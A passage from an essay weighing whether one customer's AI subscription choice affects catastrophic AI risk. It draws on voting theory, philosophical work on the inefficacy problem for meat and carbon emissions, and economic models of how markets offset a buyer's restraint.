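Voting lets people express their views at little risk to themselves. A rich voter can support higher taxes on herself with almost no risk that her vote will be the one that imposes them. But if the translator expresses her concern by buying the worse model, she is certain to get the worse model. This is a reason to expect many worried people to vote for strict AI regulation and then buy whichever model works best, and to be sincere in both.

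A quiet purchase also expresses very little to anyone else. A post announcing a cancellation, like adekcz's about OpenAI, expresses much more, but adekcz could have made the same criticisms while keeping the subscription. The translator might still get some private satisfaction from buying according to her convictions, which would count towards D for her. That satisfaction would have to be worth about $50 a year to make up for giving up the better model.

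The argument from duty is harder to apply to AI purchases. People who believe in a duty to vote usually mean a duty to take part, whichever candidate one prefers. Nobody has a duty to take part in the market for AI models, so anyone applying the argument to purchases would have to show that there is a duty to choose a particular side.

In *The Paradox of Voting*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Steelman doubts that even voting is a duty. He recommends voting if it brings satisfaction, but thinks an act that neither helps nor harms other people can't be morally required. He suggests that an hour of volunteering would probably do more good. His argument about duty fails in a close election, because a vote then has an expected benefit of $275 to other people. His point about volunteering is stronger, and it also applies to the translator if donating to a safety charity would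 do more good than changing her subscription.

### How far the analogy holds

Barnett's argument is for a voter who cares only about how her vote affects the public. The voter's counterpart in the market is a *consequentialist buyer*, who cares about how a purchase affects the total harm and not about the act itself. For this buyer, some of the differences between voting and buying matter much less than they first seem to.

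An election has, in principle, a known *threshold*, a vote total at which the outcome changes. No level of AI spending is known to make catastrophe unavoidable, and there may be no such level. That alone doesn't mean a single purchase has no effect. Thresholds in real elections are blurred too, since courts and recounts settle the closest ones. As 80,000 Hours explains, an extra vote then changes the chance of winning a dispute, so its expected effect is spread over a range of totals but doesn't disappear. If the risk of catastrophe rises smoothly with spending, every purchase adds a little to it, whereas nearly all votes change nothing.

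A voter can learn from the polls that her vote is unusually valuable, if she lives in New Mexico, or nearly worthless, if she lives in California, where it is about 16 million times less valuable. The translator has no such forecast for her AI purchase. This weakens the case for acting, because she can't save her effort for the occasions when it would matter most. The average over such different possibilities could still be large, as it is for American voters, but nobody knows how likely each possibility is for AI purchases.

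The market also has no official count of risk. Developers record every payment, but nobody publishes the total risk those payments have created. In an election, a vote that isn't pivotal can still matter because it changes the published count. Gelman (2016) recommends voting in safe states partly because the popular-vote margin affects whether people see the winner as having a mandate. OpenAI announces its paying users in round numbers, and one subscriber could conceivably push the total past the next round number. But people read that total as a measure of the product's popularity, not its safety, so the missing count of risk also weakens the case.

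Voters decide by the same deadline and can't undo their choice. Subscribers choose again every month, so a concerned buyer who learns that the developer she trusted is careless can switch within weeks instead of waiting four years. But lower demand for a product can lower its price and bring in other buyers, whereas withholding a vote from a candidate doesn't make it easier for somebody else to vote for that candidate. Subscribers are also harder to organise because they never have to decide at the same time.

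Each voter in a state has one vote, but a buyer's influence is proportional to what they spend, so each of the largest customers outweighs tens of thousands of subscribers. This weakens the case for the translator acting alone and strengthens it for anyone buying for a large organisation. *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020) similarly argues that a good consequentialist will almost never vote, but that the rare one who knows which party is better and has a large audience should persuade as many people as possible.

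That essay also doubts that most voters can tell which side is better, and this doubt may weaken the case for switching developers more than the case for voting. If the translator has confidence q that she has picked the safer developer, and a wrong choice would do as much harm as a right one would do good, she should multiply the expected benefit by 2q − 1. At 75% confidence, this halves the value, as 80,000 Hours notes for voting. At 55%, a tenth of the value remains, and below 50%, switching does more harm than good in expectation.

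A voter in a close race has a further reason to doubt her judgement, since about half of the other voters disagree with her. 80,000 Hours replies that many of them know little about politics or aren't trying to work out what is best for the world. The translator can discount other customers' choices with more confidence, because most customers choose a model for its quality or price, so its popularity is hardly evidence that it is safe. But customers can't see much of what makes a developer careful, whereas voters can read the candidates' programmes.

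For predicting what people will do, the largest difference is that buyers personally gain from choosing the riskier side. A voter already in the booth gives up nothing more by voting for the candidate who is better for everyone, while the translator gives up a better model every month that she makes the equivalent choice. It is as if polling stations paid $50 to everyone who voted for the more dangerous candidate. High turnout is therefore weak evidence that buyers will make sacrifices for safety. A consequentialist buyer, though, would count the reward as only another $50 in the cost of the safer choice, and in the earlier illustration her purchase cost the world about $400,000.

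## The comparison with carbon emissions and meat

One vote can, in rare cases, decide an election, but it is less obvious that one purchase can change how many chickens farmers raise, or that one drive can change the climate. The *inefficacy problem* is the question of what reason a person has to stop contributing to a harm when stopping seems to change nothing. Philosophers have argued about it for fifty years, and much of their work applies to the translator's $20.

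### Bandits, torturers and a Sunday drive

In 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover described a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that no villager would miss the one bean he took. Glover rejected this excuse, arguing that when a harm comes in degrees, someone who does a hundredth of what it takes to cause a noticeable harm has caused a hundredth of that harm.

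Derek Parfit developed the idea in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In his best-known case, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current through a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore effects because they are imperceptible, or chances because they are tiny.

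He also thought it was a mistake to divide a total equally among everyone who contributed to it. If five people rescue 25 others when four rescuers would have been enough, each rescuer gets credit for five lives under equal division. But all 25 would still have been saved without the fifth rescuer, who could perhaps have saved someone else instead.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked in 2005 whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. He thought governments had a duty to act on climate change. But he considered a series of moral principles and found none that showed the drive was wrong, since global warming would happen with or without it.

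The driver has a better excuse than the bandit, because the drive may leave everyone exactly as well off as before, whereas every bean the bandit takes leaves someone with less to eat.

### The expected-effect reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, usually reply that the driver has a small chance of doing a lot of harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains the reply with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Each time 25 chickens have gone, the butcher orders another crate, and a farm raises and kills 25 more. A shopper who has no idea how many other people will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference between one order and the next. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore

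1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

A single purchase will probably change nothing, but on average, each chicken she buys causes about one more chicken to suffer. The size of the crate cancels out, much as the size of the population did for voters.

A buyer's place in the queue doesn't matter. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates. He would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home, even the person who bought the 50th chicken. A purchase changes how many crates he orders only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and then every purchase that day does.

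In 2004, Alastair Norcross supposed that the American chicken industry responds only when 10,000 people, who each eat 25 chickens a year, give up chicken. One person who gives up chicken then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, which is 25 birds in expectation. Peter Singer had made a similar argument in 1980.

Kagan allows an exception. If a reliable source tells a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, she can buy the 67th knowing that her purchase won't affect the order. Much of the later argument is about how close real customers come to having this kind of information.

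### Surplus stock and unknown thresholds

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks they are quite close. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them. If customers bought more than 18,000 in a month, Richard would print 25,000 the next. Buying a shirt would cause one extra shirt to be printed, in expectation, only if the purchase had a 1 in 5,000 chance of bringing the total to exactly 18,001. The real chance is far smaller. If monthly sales average 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect is about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

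Budolfson thinks the meat trade resembles Richard's business. At every stage between the farm and the shop, businesses have a little surplus that they throw away or sell for dog food, and this surplus absorbs the change when one shopper buys less. Even if one fewer purchase lowered the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers tend to raise as many animals as their budgets, land and grazing permits allow. He concludes that the expected effect of buying meat is closer to zero than to the average effect.

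He says the same about switching off the lights, arguing that a power company can't detect one dark house. That example is unconvincing because power stations have to match demand almost instantly, so using less electricity must eventually reduce some station's output, whether or not anyone can measure it.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that surplus stock spaces thresholds further apart rather than removing them, so a purchase is less likely to cross one but has a larger effect when it does. The T-shirt customer's expected effect is tiny because she knows both where the threshold is and roughly how many shirts Richard sells. Shoppers know neither about chicken, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds. He also thinks Budolfson looks only at the short term. A rancher may keep the same herd this year whatever the price, but lower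 profits could lead him to switch to sheep next year.

The economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman make a similar argument in *Against Inefficacy Objections*. They argue that meat producers face too much competition to ignore falling demand, and that supply chains pass sales information back to farms fairly well. They add that people who give up meat influence what others eat.

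Both sides can accept the arithmetic that Allan Gibbard used against people who cheat during a gas shortage. The total effect of n purchases equals the effect of the first, plus the effect of the second given the first, and so on up to the last, so the average effect is one nth of the total. But a customer who decides not to buy only reduces the number of purchases from n to n − 1. Her effect is close to the average only if she has no reason to think that the nearest threshold is unusually far away.

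Hedden also points out that a purchase's expected effect can be far below the average and still outweigh its benefit. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, a purchase that causes only 0.01 extra chickens in expectation still does more harm than good. In the translator's case, the effect could fall even further below the average. In the earlier illustration, an impartial buyer should give up a $50 benefit unless her marginal contribution is more than 70,000 times smaller than her average share of the risk. Ordinary waste in a supply chain probably wouldn't shrink her contribution that much, but a buffer like Richard's would shrink it by a factor of 16 million.

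### Harms that may have no threshold

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky's distinction between a tiny chance of making a difference and a chance of making only a tiny difference. The expected-effect reply works best in the first case. Parfit's torturers seem to have no chance of making a difference that anyone can feel.

Kagan tries to prove that cases like the torturers can't exist. Suppose someone asks a victim, after each increase in the current, whether he is in pain. He says no at first and yes by the end, so at some step his answer must change, and he must feel something different at that step. Nefsky objected in 2011 that Kagan was dismissing an ancient puzzle about vague words. Similar reasoning would show that removing one particular grain of sand stops a heap from being a heap, which is hard to believe.

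Hedden argues more carefully that two pains can be unequal even when they're impossible to tell apart. If every step were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first, and it isn't. So at least one torturer must make the pain slightly worse, even if the victim can't tell which.

This dispute matters less for AI, because human extinction either happens or doesn't. If all customers' payments together raise its probability from, say, 1% to 10%, then adding them one at a time, in any order, must raise it at some of the steps. Nefsky's objection has more force for a milder loss of control, which could come on gradually, with no clear point at which things became worse. For extinction, Budolfson's objection is more serious, because the translator's payment may not be among those that raise the risk.

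### The harm of one person's emissions

In 2011, the philosopher John Nolt estimated that the average American's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions cause serious suffering or death for one or two people. He put the average American's share of the relevant emissions at about one two-billionth, and assumed that climate change would kill or seriously harm at least four billion people over the next thousand years. Multiplying the two numbers gives two people. The earlier AI calculation has the same form, since it spread the risk from AI evenly over the industry's spending.

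Ronald Sandler's reply to Nolt, *Beware of Averages*, questioned what an average over everyone's emissions can show about one person's. Nolt divides the total harm among emitters, like the equal division among the five rescuers, which gives an average contribution rather than a marginal one. The average may still be a fair guide to the marginal effect if emissions cross many thresholds at unpredictable points, as they plausibly do for floods, crop failures and deaths from heat.

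Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the response to climate change is very weak, and by about half a year if it is moderately strong. Broome is confident that individual emissions do harm in expectation, but his estimate of that harm varies more than tenfold depending on what everyone else does.

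Other philosophers doubt that a single drive does any harm. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* describes Budolfson's argument that if a drive pushes emissions past some dangerous level, other people's emissions would have done so a fraction of a second later anyway. Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny difference in timing can change where a storm goes or how bad it is. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to weaken the storm as to strengthen it, so the expected effects cancel out. She thinks a better reply is that global emissions may peak and then fall. If the peak coincided with a threshold, each earlier drive would have made a difference, because no later drive would have crossed the threshold in its place. But she thinks this coincidence is very unlikely.

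Nefsky also thinks the expected-effect reply, if it works, condemns too much. In Nefsky's example, Ms. Lavish heats her indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, cycles nearly everywhere and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Green's drives burns as much fuel as one of Lavish's and brings her as much pleasure, the expected-effect reply implies the same verdict on both drives. Nefsky finds it implausible that Green acts wrongly. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* likewise objects that Broome's argument proves too much.

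A consequentialist could accept that the two drives are equally bad and say that Lavish is worse because she takes many more of them. The same reasoning would apply to two AI customers, one buying her only subscription and the other her fifth. If the two payments have the same effect and bring the same benefit, a consequentialist would judge them the same way.

### When one payment could tip a training run

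The chickens and the T-shirts suggest a way to think about the translator's payment. Suppose a developer will fund a large training run if its revenue for the year passes some level. She doesn't know the level. All she knows is that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width R, and that the developer's actual revenue falls well inside that range. If she pays s, her payment makes the difference only when the level falls within the last s dollars, so

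probability of tipping the decision = s/R

If s is $240 and R is $10 billion, the probability is about 1 in 42 million. If the run would raise the probability of catastrophe by one in a thousand, the translator's payment raises it by 24 in a trillion. That is about five times the figure in the earlier illustration, though these inputs are also invented. The number of other customers doesn't appear in the formula, so a large market alone doesn't make her effect negligible. Her effect depends on how likely she thinks it is that the threshold lies close to the developer's actual revenue.

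The formula fails if she has good evidence that revenue is far from the threshold. After its November share offering, Anthropic had enough money to cover more than four years of operating costs at the 2026 rate, even if every customer left. Losing her subscription is probably no more likely to stop its next training run than losing one sale is to stop Richard's print run. That could change later, given the company's enormous commitments to buy computing power.

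Developers may also deliberately stay away from thresholds. Hedden concedes that the expected-effect reply would fail if a producer arranged its supplies so that demand rarely came near a threshold. He thinks this is unlikely for meat, because many farmers act independently and none controls world production. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and each sets its own budget and holds reserves so that it won't have to cancel its plans after a bad month. Hedden's reply to Budolfson is therefore weaker for AI than for meat.

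The decision may hardly depend on revenue. A developer might fund the run because a rival has just released a better model, or delay it because chips are late. A rival might also carry out an equivalent run if this one didn't go ahead, so preventing this one would do little good. The translator's payment may also affect prices, and so change what other customers pay.

Budolfson's point about timing applies here too. If a developer starts the run as soon as it has collected enough money, losing one customer only delays the start. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI takes in about $1,270 a second, so it would replace the customer's $240 in a fifth of a second. If it checked its accounts only once a quarter, the lost payment would have a 1 in 42 million chance of delaying the run by three months, which is the same expected delay.

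Even a delay of a fifth of a second might matter, because the stakes are so high. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a year's delay would reduce it to 8%. If the benefit is proportional to the delay, a fifth of a second lowers the probability by about 1 in 8 billion, which prevents roughly one expected death. This assumes that only a lack of money holds OpenAI back, and that nobody else would build the dangerous system in the meantime. Both assumptions are doubtful, and they matter far more than how short the delay is.

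### Emissions add up, but developers may not

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it, and warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions. No single driver or company could cause all of that warming. It therefore makes some sense to divide climate harm among emitters, even if the result is only an average.

Loss of control could come from one system, because a single developer's model could meet all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions. How much it helps to stop one developer then depends on how dangerous the others are. Suppose there are k developers, and each independently has a probability q of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

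1 − (1 − q)^k

With five developers and a q of 3%, the total risk is about 14%, and removing one developer lowers it by 2.7 percentage points. At this level, the risks very nearly add up, as emissions do. If q is 80%, the total risk is 99.97%, and removing one developer lowers it by only 0.13 points. Someone who thinks every developer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe therefore has less reason to boycott one of them than someone who thinks each is a little dangerous.

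Real developers aren't independent, because they copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. If their systems share a flaw, the first company to reach a certain level of capability may cause the catastrophe, and stopping that company may only let the next one cause it. But a developer that finds a way to make its systems safer could publish the method and lower the risk from every developer's systems.

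If other people will certainly cause the harm whatever the translator does, she may have no reason to give anything up. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) argues that this is no defect in consequentialism, since the fault then lies with the people causing the harm. In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson defends the more general claim that nobody has to make a sacrifice they know is futile. But the translator doesn't know that switching is futile. Like the shopper in Kagan's example, she has only strong evidence that it will probably change nothing.

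### Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

Perhaps the translator should refuse to pay even if her $20 is certain to change nothing. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for harms in which they intentionally participate, however little difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About a thousand planes took part, so the city would have burned even if one had stayed behind, but Kutz still holds each airman accountable for joining in.

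The translator shares no plan with the developer or its other customers and only wants good translations, so she is less like the airmen than an engineer who knowingly helps to train a dangerous model is. Budolfson also objects to complicity arguments about shopping on the grounds that a shopper doesn't support a factory farm if her purchase never affects its revenue. This objection doesn't apply to an AI subscriber, because her payment goes directly to the developer, with no butcher or wholesaler to absorb it. She supports the company financially, even if it would build the same models without her.

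An argument from *fair shares* starts with what people owe as a group. *Climate Harms* questions whether the expected harm of one person's emissions makes it wrong not to offset them, and finds a stronger argument in the harm emitters do together. If emitters ought to halve their total emissions, it seems fair to ask each of them to make part of the cut. Kagan worries that a group's duty may not pass to its members, and that it is unclear what a member should do when the group's duty conflicts with her own.

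Fair shares are harder to work out for AI than for carbon emissions. Scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide would cause a given amount of warming, and governments have negotiated targets. But nobody has set a safe total for AI spending that customers could divide among themselves, and worried customers don't agree on whether to cut the total or send more of it to careful developers.

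*Universalisation* is the test of what would happen if everyone did the same. If every customer bought the most capable model regardless of safety, developers would have little commercial reason to be careful, so the translator's purchase seems to fail a test of this kind. But her purchase also fits other descriptions. She may be buying the best tool for her work while voting for strict regulation, and the world might be quite safe if everyone did that. Kagan thinks the test won't appeal to consequentialists anyway, because it depends on what would happen if everyone acted alike, and not everyone will.

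Nefsky proposed in 2017 that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Parfit had imagined a crowd of people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. The men share all the water, so one pint gives each man only a drop or so. Nefsky holds that a pint still helps, provided the men might otherwise go thirsty because too few people contribute. *What is the point of helping?* (2019) argues that helping in this sense can't be what gives people a reason to contribute. It is hard to see how a person's help benefits the wounded if they would be no thirstier without it.

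Even on Nefsky's account, the translator helps by switching only if it is possible both that enough customers will switch to lower the risk and that too few will. ChatGPT was still gaining paying users quickly in 2026, so a mass departure over safety looks unlikely, though not impossible. Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that moral reasons to do with participation can't solve the inefficacy problem on their own. An account must first explain how an individual act could serve its purpose, and other considerations can then add to that. If she is right, complicity and fairness may strengthen the translator's reason to switch, but an account would still need to explain what switching achieves.

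### A test case in universities

Both kinds of argument appear in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (de Fine Licht, 2025), which studies a real purchasing decision. De Fine Licht asks whether a single university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. He considers the harms of pollution, exploited workers and lost privacy, but not loss of control.

De Fine Licht thinks the arguments about making a difference mostly fail, because AI companies train general models for everyone and one university's ban wouldn't change how many they train. He responds to Parfit's warning against ignoring tiny effects and Broome's argument from expected harm by saying that a university's contribution to climate change is effectively zero. But Kagan and Hedden agree that one purchase is very unlikely to matter. They disagree with Budolfson about whether the possible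 harm is large enough to make up for the low probability. De Fine Licht estimates neither the probability nor the harm, so he can't settle the question by pointing out that the contribution is small.

He is more cautious about water. Data centres use water for cooling whenever they run a model, so each student's use might matter even if training would go ahead regardless. But a ban may not reduce that use, because students could carry on in secret. He also finds it plausible that a policy at MIT or Harvard might spread to other universities, but not a policy at a less prestigious one.

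He answers the complicity argument by saying that exploitation isn't built into AI. Some companies treat workers better than others, and a university can choose among them or use tools based on open models. He similarly answers the universalisation argument by saying that a university that buys carefully, teaches responsible use and presses companies to improve is acting on a principle every university could follow. These replies give the translator a reason to switch to a better developer rather than give up AI, if she can find out which developer is better.

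His last argument is that a consistent ban would extend much too far. Computers contain minerals from mines that pollute and exploit workers, so a university that refused all involvement in such harms could hardly operate. Few products carry a risk of loss of control over AI, but someone who refused to fund advanced AI in any way would still have to give up a great deal, because Google and Amazon develop it and earn money from searches, online shopping and the servers behind many other companies' websites. A customer could instead adopt the more modest aim of switching whenever a more careful developer's model is nearly as good.

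## How markets offset one buyer's restraint

Kagan's butcher charges the same price however many chickens he sells, but in most markets lower demand lowers the price, which brings in other buyers. If the translator's cancellation makes AI slightly cheaper, someone else may subscribe as a result. This effect, where other people's purchases offset one buyer's restraint, is called *dampening*.

*Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) shows that a consequentialist buyer is mistaken to ignore dampening, even though one customer among 100 million has almost no effect on the price. Economists usually treat such a customer as a *price-taker*, who acts as if prices were fixed. *Ethical Consumerism* (Trammell, 2024) also finds that buyers with ethical concerns generally prefer not to act this way.

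### Why the offset does not shrink in a large market

Suppose the translator shares a market with I other buyers and I sellers, where I is a large number. At price p, each of the other buyers wants D(p) units and each seller supplies S(p). If the translator buys c units, the price settles where demand equals supply:

c + I × D(p) = I × S(p)

Let D′ and S′ be the amounts by which one buyer's demand and one seller's supply change when the price rises by a dollar. D′ is negative, because people buy less when the price goes up. Differentiating the equation gives the translator's effect on the price:

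dp/dc = 1 / [I × (S′ − D′)]

In a market a million times larger, her effect on the price is a million times smaller, but a million times as many people respond to it. When she gives up one unit, each of the others buys a tiny bit more, and multiplying by I gives their total response:

−D′ / (S′ − D′)

Total production therefore falls by only

S′ / (S′ − D′)

The variable I cancels out of both expressions. They add up to one, so production falls by whatever part of her restraint the other buyers don't offset.

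The result is easier to use with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, ε_S, is the percentage by which sellers increase production when the price rises by 1%. If demand falls by ε_D percent for the same rise, the share of her restraint that remains is

ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D)

With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of −1.5, production falls by 25% of the amount the buyer gives up. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is unchanged, production falls by 67% of that amount. Restraint therefore reduces production more when sellers can easily adjust output than when a shortage of equipment or materials keeps it fixed.

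Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the share of one buyer's restraint that others offset equals the share of a sales tax that falls on sellers. Researchers could therefore estimate this share from studies of who really pays existing taxes.

Budolfson's argument about surplus stock relied on producers not noticing a lost sale. Dampening happens even if producers notice every lost sale, because they sell to somebody else. Dampening partly supports the *replacement excuse*, which is that if I don't buy something, someone else will. In the first example, other people buy three-quarters of what the translator gives up.

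### Why concerned buyers still buy too much

Suppose a subscription does $8 of harm to the world, and the translator cares about that harm as much as a benevolent planner would. If 25% of her restraint remains after the market adjusts, giving up the subscription prevents only $2 of harm. She will buy it if it is worth at least $2 more to her than it costs, whereas the planner would want her to buy it only if it were worth at least $8 more.

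Her choice makes sense given how everyone else will respond. But if all buyers cut back together, nobody is left to buy the subscriptions they give up, so each one given up prevents the full $8 of harm. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that a competitive market produces too much of a harmful good even when every buyer weighs the harm exactly as a social planner does. If supply and demand are straight lines, the fraction of the ideal reduction that these buyers achieve equals the fraction of one buyer's restraint that the market doesn't offset. In this example, both are a quarter.

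The market causes the problem. If families raised their own cattle and never traded them, a family that ate one fewer animal would raise one fewer, and no other family would eat more. Families who fully counted the harm would then choose the right amount.

People who overlook dampening also do better in a market with a single product. They cut back further because they expect each unit they give up to reduce the total by one. Many people in the same paper's survey expected this too.

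Buyers' expectations can also keep consumption high. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine travellers who care a lot about reaching a holiday resort 1,000 km away and only a little about going further. If everyone stops at 1,000 km, few people fly more when one traveller's restraint lowers fares, so restraint works and travellers have a reason to continue it. If everyone already flies further, lower fares lead to much more flying, and restraint seems pointless. They think the second outcome is more likely, because people were consuming heavily before they learned about the harm. A temporary shock, such as a jump in oil prices, could move the market to the better outcome and leave it there.

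### Taxes and caps

When all buyers are selfish, a tax on each unit and a cap on total output can achieve the same result in this model. With concerned buyers, the tax works better, as Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt had already shown in 2022. Under a binding cap, producers use every permit, so a buyer who cuts back frees a permit for someone else's purchase. Total output stays the same, so she loses her reason to cut back. Under a tax, production can fall when she buys less.

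A government could do even better by adjusting the tax to keep the consumer price fixed, since dampening works through the price. Kaufmann and colleagues consider that unrealistic, but a tax that rises when the pre-tax price falls would have some of the same effect.

A cap can be better when it applies in only one country. A buyer's restraint then leaves domestic production at the cap but can reduce imports. If foreign producers do twice as much harm per unit, the cap is better whenever foreign supply responds to the price more strongly than domestic demand does. Kaufmann and colleagues use this result to correct the common belief that buying less steel in the European Union can't reduce emissions because the EU caps them.

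Under a national cap on the computing power used for AI, other users would similarly take whatever worried customers gave up. A charge on computing power would preserve more of the effect of their restraint, but that is a good reason to prefer a charge only if voluntary restraint is an important part of the plan. If a government knew roughly how much computing power was dangerous, keeping the total below that level would matter far more than keeping customers motivated to hold back.

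### Choosing between two products

The translator is mainly choosing between developers, and in that case dampening can be complete. Kaufmann and colleagues consider two equally useful products, one of which does less harm. They first assume *unit demand*, meaning everyone buys exactly one unit of one of the two.

Suppose 100 million people each want one AI subscription. At $20, a careful developer will supply 40 million subscriptions and a careless one will supply 60 million. The translator expects everyone else to buy whichever is cheaper. If she switches to the careful developer, its price rises very slightly, and a customer with no preference switches to the careless one. The careful developer still has 40 million customers, so the total harm is unchanged, and the translator has no reason to pay more for the careful product.

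If every buyer reasons this way, their expectations about one another are correct. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that with unit demand, there is always an equilibrium like this, in which the two products cost the same and concerned buyers act as if they were selfish. All of them might be willing to pay to reduce the harm, but neither prices nor purchases would show it.

There may also be a better equilibrium, in which the careful product costs more and the most concerned buyers pay the difference. The buyer who is just willing to pay it satisfies

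price difference = k × d × (harm of careless product − harm of careful product)

k is how much a buyer would pay to prevent one unit of harm, and d is the share of her switch that others don't undo. If the products do similar amounts of harm, a small change in the price difference makes many buyers switch, which lowers d. Choosing between the products then matters even less, so buyers become more sensitive to price, and d keeps falling until it reaches zero. The selfish equilibrium is then the only equilibrium. The same happens if the careful developer has great difficulty expanding.

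The better equilibrium also exists if the difference in harm is large enough and some buyers care very little about it. A customer who thinks one developer is far safer than another therefore has more reason to hope that switching works than one who sees only a slight difference. Her switch would also prevent more harm if it did work.

In the selfish equilibrium, buyers give developers no reward for becoming safer. An observer who saw that a careful developer's product had no higher price or sales than its rivals might conclude that customers didn't care about safety, and so underestimate their support for regulation.

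When Kaufmann and colleagues let buyers choose how much to buy, switching products still achieves nothing in the selfish equilibrium, but buying less reduces total production, though by less than the buyer cuts back. Buying more of the careful product can do harm, even if that product is itself harmless, because it raises the price and sends other buyers to the careless one. In the example, if both developers' supply rises in proportion to the price, 60% of any extra production comes from the careless developer. A customer who adds a careful subscription while keeping the one she has can therefore do harm.

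*Social Responsibility in Secondary Markets* (Kaufmann, Kornemann and Kőszegi, 2025) finds a similar effect with used goods. Environmentally concerned buyers can raise second-hand prices and so push other people towards new products. Old AI models don't run out as used coats do, because a developer can copy them at almost no cost, but they need chips to run.

Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless tell consumers that their purchases have an effect, and that those who care about it should change what they buy, keeping the effects across markets in mind. They also conclude that consumer responsibility can't solve the problem and that policy has to change as well. In the earlier illustration, the translator's subscription cost the world about $400,000. If dampening offset 75% of the reduction in harm, giving up the subscription would still prevent about $100,000 of harm, far more than the $50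 she would lose. Dampening would change an impartial buyer's decision only if less than about one part in 8,000 of her effect remained, so the most important question is whether dampening is complete.

### How well the model fits AI

In the model, many small sellers face a price that moves with every purchase. But only a few companies develop the leading AI systems, and they post their prices, so ChatGPT Plus will still cost $20 after the translator cancels.

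Kaufmann and colleagues expect posted prices to make little difference on average. Suppose OpenAI would cut its price if a million subscribers left, and the cut would attract 600,000 new ones. If the translator has no idea how close OpenAI is to that decision, then by Kagan's reasoning about crates of chickens, her cancellation has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the cut. It therefore brings in 0.6 new subscribers in expectation, which weakens the case for restraint.

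Market power may matter more. A company that sets its own price weighs what it earns from each customer against how many it would lose by charging more. If it can serve more people at a constant cost per person, and the customers who leave over safety are about as sensitive to price as those who stay, its most profitable price doesn't change, so there is no dampening. But if those who leave would have tolerated a higher price than those who stay, the company has a reason to cut its price. Kaufmann and colleagues say dampening is likely to work differently when sellers have market power, especially when their profits pay for something harmful, as a developer's might.

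AI models also differ in quality. If everyone agreed that the careful model was worth 80% as much as its rival, the two would offer equal value for money instead of selling at equal prices, and the careful model would sell for $16 when its rival cost $20. The lower price would make up for the lower quality, so the translator would lose nothing overall by choosing the careful model, but the choice would achieve nothing. A concerned customer who finds a careful model at a discount may be seeing the price that keeps other buyers indifferent between the models.

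But customers don't agree about which model is best. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied businesses' use of models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and found that no single model dominated across uses. *Open-source* models, which other companies can also run, cost 90% less than comparably intelligent *closed* ones, which developers keep to themselves. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models still handled an average of 80% of OpenRouter's monthly traffic, though they cost about six times as much as open-source ones.

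Businesses keep paying six times as much for some models, so they probably don't treat the models as interchangeable. This should make one customer's decision to switch more effective, because fewer others are ready to take her place when the price changes slightly. But OpenRouter handles less than 1% of all use, and nothing suggests that businesses pay extra for closed models because they think the developers are more careful about loss of control. They may pay more because of reliability, habit or abilities that intelligence tests miss.

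The careful developer's growth may not come from its rival's users either. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some new models on OpenRouter mostly took users from competing models, while others mostly attracted new ones. If customers' money helps the careful developer release a model that attracts new users, total AI use rises, and the rival may not lose any users.

### When computing power is scarce

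In the model, markets offset a buyer's restraint most when capacity is fixed. Suppose a developer has no spare chips and can't get more for a year. The supply elasticity is zero for that year, so the translator's cancellation doesn't reduce total use. Its effect depends on who gets the computing time she gives up.

If the developer has been turning customers away at $20, one of them replaces the customer who cancels, and use and revenue stay the same. If existing subscribers get faster answers or higher limits instead, use still doesn't fall, but the developer loses $20. The developer might also give the freed chips to its researchers. It would then lose the $20 but have slightly more computing power for building stronger models, so cancelling out of fear of those models could help the developer build them.

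Switching runs into a different problem when chips are scarce. A careful developer with no spare chips can serve the translator only by turning away another customer or giving all its customers less computing power, and a customer it turns away may go to the careless rival.

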